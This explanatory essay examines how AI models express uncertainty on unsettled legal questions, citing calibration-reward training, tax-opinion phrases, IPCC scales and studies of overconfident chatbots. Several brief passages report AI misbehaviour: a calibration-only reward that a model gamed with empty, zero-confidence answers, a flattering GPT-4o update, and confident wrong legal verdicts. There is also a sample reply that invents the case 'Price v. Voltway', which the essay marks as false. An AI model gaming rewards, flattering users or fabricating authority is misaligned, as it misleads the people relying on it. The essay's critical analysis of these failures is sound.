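Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the rewarded attempts become more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, as in the benchmarks that favour guessing. This may be why reasoning training made models less likely to abstain in AbstentionBench. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to state their confidence with each answer.

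Damani and colleagues' method, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The part after the minus sign is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 30% confidence loses only 0.09.

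If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating exactly that probability, and its average reward is then p². This is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model has no reason to give a bad answer just to be right about its confidence. But when Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, without correctness, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right.

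For the main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, and every question also came with irrelevant paragraphs. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

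| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Standard reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, training with the standard reward worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the error. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34.

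An error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of them, the model gave mutually exclusive answers confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. The gain on HotpotQA was also smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error was 36 points with the standard reward and 23 with RLCR. The HotpotQA test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, so the 3-point figure does not show how well the model handles missing evidence.

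Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention directly, with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. The resulting model's calibration error on HotpotQA was 31 points, much higher than with RLCR. But to measure this error, the researchers had to tell the model never to abstain, so the result doesn't show whether the model had learned when to abstain.

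### From missing passages to open questions

In both training studies, the researchers took questions with known answers and deleted passages from the accompanying text, so a model could do well by noticing that the remaining text didn't cover the question.

Open legal questions often look quite different from those in LegalRewardBench, where the researchers had removed all the closely related passages, leaving mostly unrelated ones. A lawyer searching for section 766A in January 2026 would have found *Pettit* and rulings from other states, all on the right topic. A model that has learned to abstain when nothing matches could easily mistake one of them for the answer.

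There are some signs that the training teaches a more general skill. The general pairs improved performance on Victorian law, and RLCR improved calibration on subjects that its training questions did not cover. A model that is better at judging whether a source supports its answer should be less likely to misread *Pettit*. This is a reasonable hope, but nobody has tested it on questions that were really undecided.

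RLCR also can't train a model directly on most open questions, because its reward depends on whether each answer was right. In mathematics, a proof checker can sometimes supply that reward without an answer key. In law, developers could wait for courts to rule and reward accurate forecasts, but this would mainly teach a model to predict judges. The model could learn to forecast the rulings of Nebraska's court very accurately and still describe its forecasts as existing law.

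Better training material would cover different reasons an answer can be missing. For example, developers could give a model a complete database of Nebraska decisions as it stood in January 2026, before the ethanol ruling. The right reply would be that no Nebraska court had decided the question. Given the March version, which includes the ruling, the model should cite it. In a third version, developers could remove the ruling and tell the model that the database is incomplete. The model should then say only that its search did not settle the question.

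To teach a model when to say "no court has ruled" and when to say only "I found no ruling", a developer would have to reward the two replies differently. The model would then have to judge whether its sources were complete enough and its search thorough enough to support the first, stronger claim.

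## How should an answer express uncertainty when there is nothing to cite?

An answer to an open question should say that the writer found nothing that settles it, and then still give a view, with reasons and a level of confidence. Several professions have set ways of doing this, which a language model could copy. But stating doubts helps only if readers notice them and the writer doesn't attach the same doubts to every answer.

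### How tax lawyers grade their confidence

An American company planning an unusual transaction often asks a law firm for a tax opinion, a letter about how the law treats the transaction. By convention, the firm uses a key phrase to tell the company how likely its position is to hold up if challenged in court.

| Phrase | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| The position "will" succeed | About 90–95% or more |
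| It "should" succeed | About 70–80% |
| It is "more likely than not" to succeed | Above 50% |
| "Substantial authority" supports it | About 40% |
| It has a "reasonable basis" | About 20% |

Only "more likely than not" has a percentage in the Treasury's penalty regulations. The others are rules of thumb, and firms differ on them.

These phrases affect how much the client may have to pay. A taxpayer who substantially underpays can owe a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but can usually avoid it if substantial authority supported the position they took. If the position had only a reasonable basis, which is a weaker standard, the taxpayer can usually still avoid the penalty by disclosing the position on the tax return.

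The regulations also allow a well-reasoned reading of the statute to count as substantial authority when there is nothing else to cite. Treatises and the opinions of other tax professionals do not count as authority, although their reasoning may help. A model that followed these rules would present its own reading of a statute as its own, and would not cite a law firm's blog post as if it were a ruling.

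People can still use a confidence scale dishonestly. The Texas law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist sold buyers of abusive tax shelters opinion letters with the favourable wording they wanted, and closed in 2007 after agreeing to pay a $76 million penalty. A chatbot may likewise overstate its confidence in an answer when users show they are hoping for it.

### Arguing for new law openly

The American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, let lawyers argue in good faith for extending, changing or reversing existing law. The same rules require lawyers to tell the court about any directly adverse authority they know of from the controlling jurisdiction, if the other side has not mentioned it.

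Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Castel applied in *Mata*, similarly allows arguments for establishing new law. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 said that lawyers don't have to label such an argument, but that judges should be more tolerant of those who do.

Mata's lawyers could therefore have argued openly that *Fishman* should not control. They would probably still have lost, but a judge would have had little reason to penalise them for trying.

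### Separating likelihood from evidence

Suppose two lawyers each give a client a 60% chance of winning. The first has read twelve rulings from other states, seven of which favour the client. The second has found no rulings and is relying on the wording of a statute. One new decision should barely change the first estimate but could easily overturn the second.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has two scales for expressing this difference, which Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010) set out in a guidance note for IPCC authors. The first scale is for likelihood. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33% and 66%. The second is for confidence in the finding, from very low to very high. Authors choose a confidence level based on how good the evidence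 is and how far it agrees.

In 2021, for example, the IPCC reported low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones. Low confidence here means that the records are too poor to support a firm conclusion either way, though a reader could mistake it for a claim that the number has probably not changed.

A lawyer or a model could use both scales. A client learns more from "probably yes, on thin evidence" than from "probably yes".

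### A court that left a question open

In 1994, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court found nothing in international law that specifically authorised these weapons. By eleven votes to three, it also found no complete ban. All fourteen judges agreed that any use would have to comply with the laws of war.

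The judges split seven to seven on the hardest point, and the president's casting vote decided the wording. The Court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

The Court's opinion is a good model of how to limit doubt. The Court answered the parts it thought it could, identified the one situation it could not resolve, and published the votes. Rosalyn Higgins, one of the dissenting judges, objected that the Court had declared a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear") on the issue that mattered most. Another judge, Vladlen Vereshchetin, thought that a court giving advice should not be blamed for indecision when the law is inconclusive.

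Both views have merit. A government would be most likely to consider using the weapons in the extreme case, so the opinion gave states the least help where they most needed it. But the Court was advising the General Assembly and did not have to decide between two parties. The Nebraska justices in the ethanol case had two companies waiting for a result, so they could not have answered "it is not clear". A model giving advice is usually in the Court's position, and can leave a question open if the law does.

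### When official guidance hides the doubt

Professionals don't always admit uncertainty. In *Simplexity* (2017), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky found that the US Internal Revenue Service's public guides to tax law sometimes present contested law as clear rules, add the agency's own interpretations, or leave out exceptions. They call the result "simplexity", a simple explanation of law that remains complex.

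Some of the simplifications favour the government, so people may pay tax that they had a respectable argument for not owing. Others favour taxpayers, who may then claim a deduction that the agency later challenges. They generally can't defend themselves in court by pointing to the guide. Wealthier taxpayers can hire an adviser who knows where the law is uncertain.

The agency can reasonably defend simplifying, because few people can read the tax code and a guide that described every dispute would be useless to most of them. Blank and Osofsky studied the guides' wording and did not measure how much money anyone lost by following them. Still, chatbots now explain the law to even more people, often by summarising pages like these. A chatbot that accurately repeats an official guide can still mislead someone about whether the law is settled.

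### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new edition, built around five values, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

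Under the new edition, models should also approach questions objectively by default. They may take a side when a user explicitly asks, but not merely because they think the user would like it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) connects this rule to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter people. The rule doesn't settle how to treat leading questions, such as "Why should we ban bottled water?"

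In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked the possible replies from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ordering is much better than the usual benchmark scoring, which treats the last three items as equal. It fits open questions less well, because they may have no right answer to be confident about. The best reply to the Nebraska question in January 2026 would have combined the first two items, stating firmly that the writer had found no controlling decision and then giving a hedged view of what the court should do.

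As a rule of thumb, OpenAI also told models to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The stakes matter as well as the degree of doubt. By default, models were to use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to give percentages only when asked.

One of the edition's examples is close to a question that no authority has settled. A user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has given a reason. The approved reply describes what reports suggest, adds a possible reason of its own, and notes that there is no official confirmation. OpenAI rejected a reply that stated the reason as fact. It also rejected one that said the reason was hard to know and "all just speculation", because that gave the user nothing to work with.

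Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a significant weakness here, because most questions that no authority has settled are difficult.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In a summary of it, Anthropic asks Claude to hold high standards of honesty and to use good judgement under moral uncertainty and disagreement. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists "calibrated" among the things the honesty section covers.

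These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but OpenAI wrote that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic wrote that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. *SpecEval* (2025) found significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. One example of such a gap was an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

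### Two answers to an invented question

Suppose the invented US state of Lakeland passed a Garage Act in 1961. The Act makes a garage keeper who "takes charge of a vehicle for payment" liable if someone steals the vehicle. A driver leaves an electric car plugged in overnight at a fenced charging lot, pays for the electricity and takes the key home. The car is gone by morning. The driver asks two AI systems whether the Act makes the lot's operator liable.

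No Lakeland court has considered a charging lot. The nearest decision is *Dunmore v. Harbour Hotel* (1988), in which the state's highest court applied the Act to a hotel because its staff had taken a guest's keys. The first system answers:

> Yes, the operator is liable. Lakeland courts have consistently treated charging lots as garages. In *Dunmore v. Harbour Hotel* (1988), the Supreme Court held that any business that keeps vehicles overnight for payment takes charge of them. The Court of Appeals applied this rule to electric cars in *Price v. Voltway* (2021). You can claim the full value of your car.

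This answer contains three kinds of false support. It invents *Price*, which does not exist even in Lakeland. It misuses *Dunmore*, where the court relied on the hotel having the keys. It also uses the word "consistently", which implies a consensus among courts that have never ruled. Someone who looked up the case names would catch *Price* but might take *Dunmore* as confirmation. Adding "please consult a lawyer" at the end would not correct any of these errors.

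The second system answers:

> Probably not, but I found no Lakeland decision about charging lots. I searched the published decisions of the state's appeal courts up to 1 December 2026 and read all nine that discuss when a garage "takes charge" of a vehicle. I did not search trial court rulings or other states' cases. The closest decision is *Dunmore v. Harbour Hotel* (1988), which applied the Act to a hotel because its staff had taken a guest's keys, but did not discuss drivers who keep their keys. The comparison with a charging lot is mine. Your best argument is that the operator controlled the fence and the gate, so it could protect the car overnight and you could not. The operator's best argument is that you kept the key and paid only for electricity, so it never took charge of the car. I find the operator's argument stronger. I would give it about a 65% chance in Lakeland's highest court,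 but that figure is rough because I am relying on the Act's wording and one loosely similar case. A parking fee on your receipt, or a sign promising security, would make your case much better. A ruling from a state with a similar law could also change my view.

The answer's first line gives both the conclusion and the main reason to doubt it, because some people will read no further. The answer states only "I found no decision" because the system did not search the trial courts.

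The driver can check each part separately. A lawyer might agree that *Dunmore* is the closest case and still think control of the gate matters more than the key. A later ruling could test the 65% forecast, while the two arguments would remain useful whoever won. Labelling the analogy stops the driver from telling a court that *Dunmore* compared hotels with charging lots.

Most people won't want six paragraphs, so the same system could give a shorter reply: "I found no Lakeland ruling on charging lots. The operator probably isn't liable, because you kept your key, but you could argue otherwise. It's worth checking whether your receipt includes a parking fee." This leaves out the search details and the percentage, which the driver can ask for, but keeps the most important admission, that the system found no ruling.

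### Is hedging useless?

A warning that appears on every answer doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and adds "I may be wrong" to all 100. Readers would have to check every answer to find the 20 errors. If the model instead hedged only 30 answers, 15 of them wrong, readers could find three-quarters of the errors by checking those 30, and 65 of the other 70 answers would be right.

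Even carefully chosen vague words can mean different things to the people who agree on them. In 1951, US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

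Definitions only partly solve this. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Readers' estimates were less extreme than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the definitions. For example, they took "very likely" to mean less than 90%. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their estimates closer to that range.

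These results are evidence against avoiding percentages by default. But a percentage is only as reliable as the model's calibration, and in Demir's pilot GPT-6 Luna stated high confidence even in its wrong answers. A phrase with a rough figure and a note on what the figure refers to is probably the best compromise for a decision that matters. For a casual question, "probably" is enough.

### Confident errors on Indian contract law

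In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked three consumer chatbots to decide 60 disputes under Indian contract law and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. They measured the high-confidence error rate, the share of all 60 answers that were wrong and rated at least 9.

| System | Right | Average confidence | High-confidence error rate | Errors rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
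| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 88.3% | 9.4 | 6.7% | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 76.7% | 8.8 | 15.0% | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 68.3% | 9.1 | 31.7% | 19 of 19 |

The last column is the most worrying because every one of Meta AI's errors came with a rating of 9 or 10, so a user who checked only its less confident answers would have caught none of them. But the headline rate depends on both accuracy and confidence. A system that always gave itself 10 and was wrong 5% of the time would score better than all three, even though its ratings would not help users tell which answers were wrong.

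In 2018, India's parliament amended the law on when courts should order someone to carry out a contract. One dispute depended on whether the change covers contracts people had already signed, which was unclear. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled, missed the recall, and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. Later in their paper, John and colleagues themselves refer to the "prospective nature" of recent amendments when discussing this dispute, as if the point were settled.

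The prompt made such errors more likely. It told each chatbot to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court judge and give "a definitive verdict", which discouraged them from saying the law was uncertain. John and colleagues acknowledge this pressure. But the chatbots could still have signalled doubt with a low rating, and Meta AI never did so when it was wrong.

### Do readers notice?

The full title of the Indian study also asks whether students know when legal AI is wrong, but the researchers did not test this. They surveyed 380 law students about their habits without showing them any right or wrong answers. Nearly 79% said an AI had given them a fake case at least once, and 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. About 53% said they only sometimes check AI output.

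Students who had come across fake cases several times rated how often they verify citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had never come across one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students more careful, but note that the survey can't establish this. It is just as plausible that students who check more citations find more fakes. Some students who reported no fake cases may have submitted one without knowing.

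In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

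When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers do respond to expressions of doubt. The result about length is a reason to be wary of answers like the longer one about the charging lot, because six careful paragraphs may look like strong support for a conclusion based on one loosely similar case.

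The wording of a hedge matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

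This is a problem for open questions, where the impersonal version is often the accurate one. The law on charging lots is unclear to everybody, not only to the model. A specific statement such as "I found no Lakeland decision" may work better than either phrase, since it is in the first person and also tells the reader something about the law. None of these studies tested such a statement. Their questions had known answers, so the ideal reader would have trusted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. Researchers studying open questions would have to measure directly whether readers notice that the point is arguable.

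### Telling doubt from evasion

A writer can also hedge to avoid blame. "Courts may differ, and much depends on the facts" is true of almost any legal question, so it is safe to say. A model that gives this reply about the charging lot avoids a false citation but leaves the driver no better informed.

Writers who are honest about their uncertainty usually specify what they don't know. The International Court of Justice named the one circumstance it could not resolve, and the better Lakeland answer named the missing fact that would help the driver most. Evasive writers tend to express the same doubt about every point, including those they could have checked. For example, the Lexis+ AI answer about medical leave described a disagreement among courts even though the tool had the controlling decision available.

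A user who suspects the model is evading the question can ask which answer it leans toward and what would change that answer. If the model can't name a fact or a ruling that would matter, its uncertainty probably doesn't come from analyzing the question. The user still needs to check the reply, because a model can invent a plausible reason for doubt as easily as it can invent a legal case.
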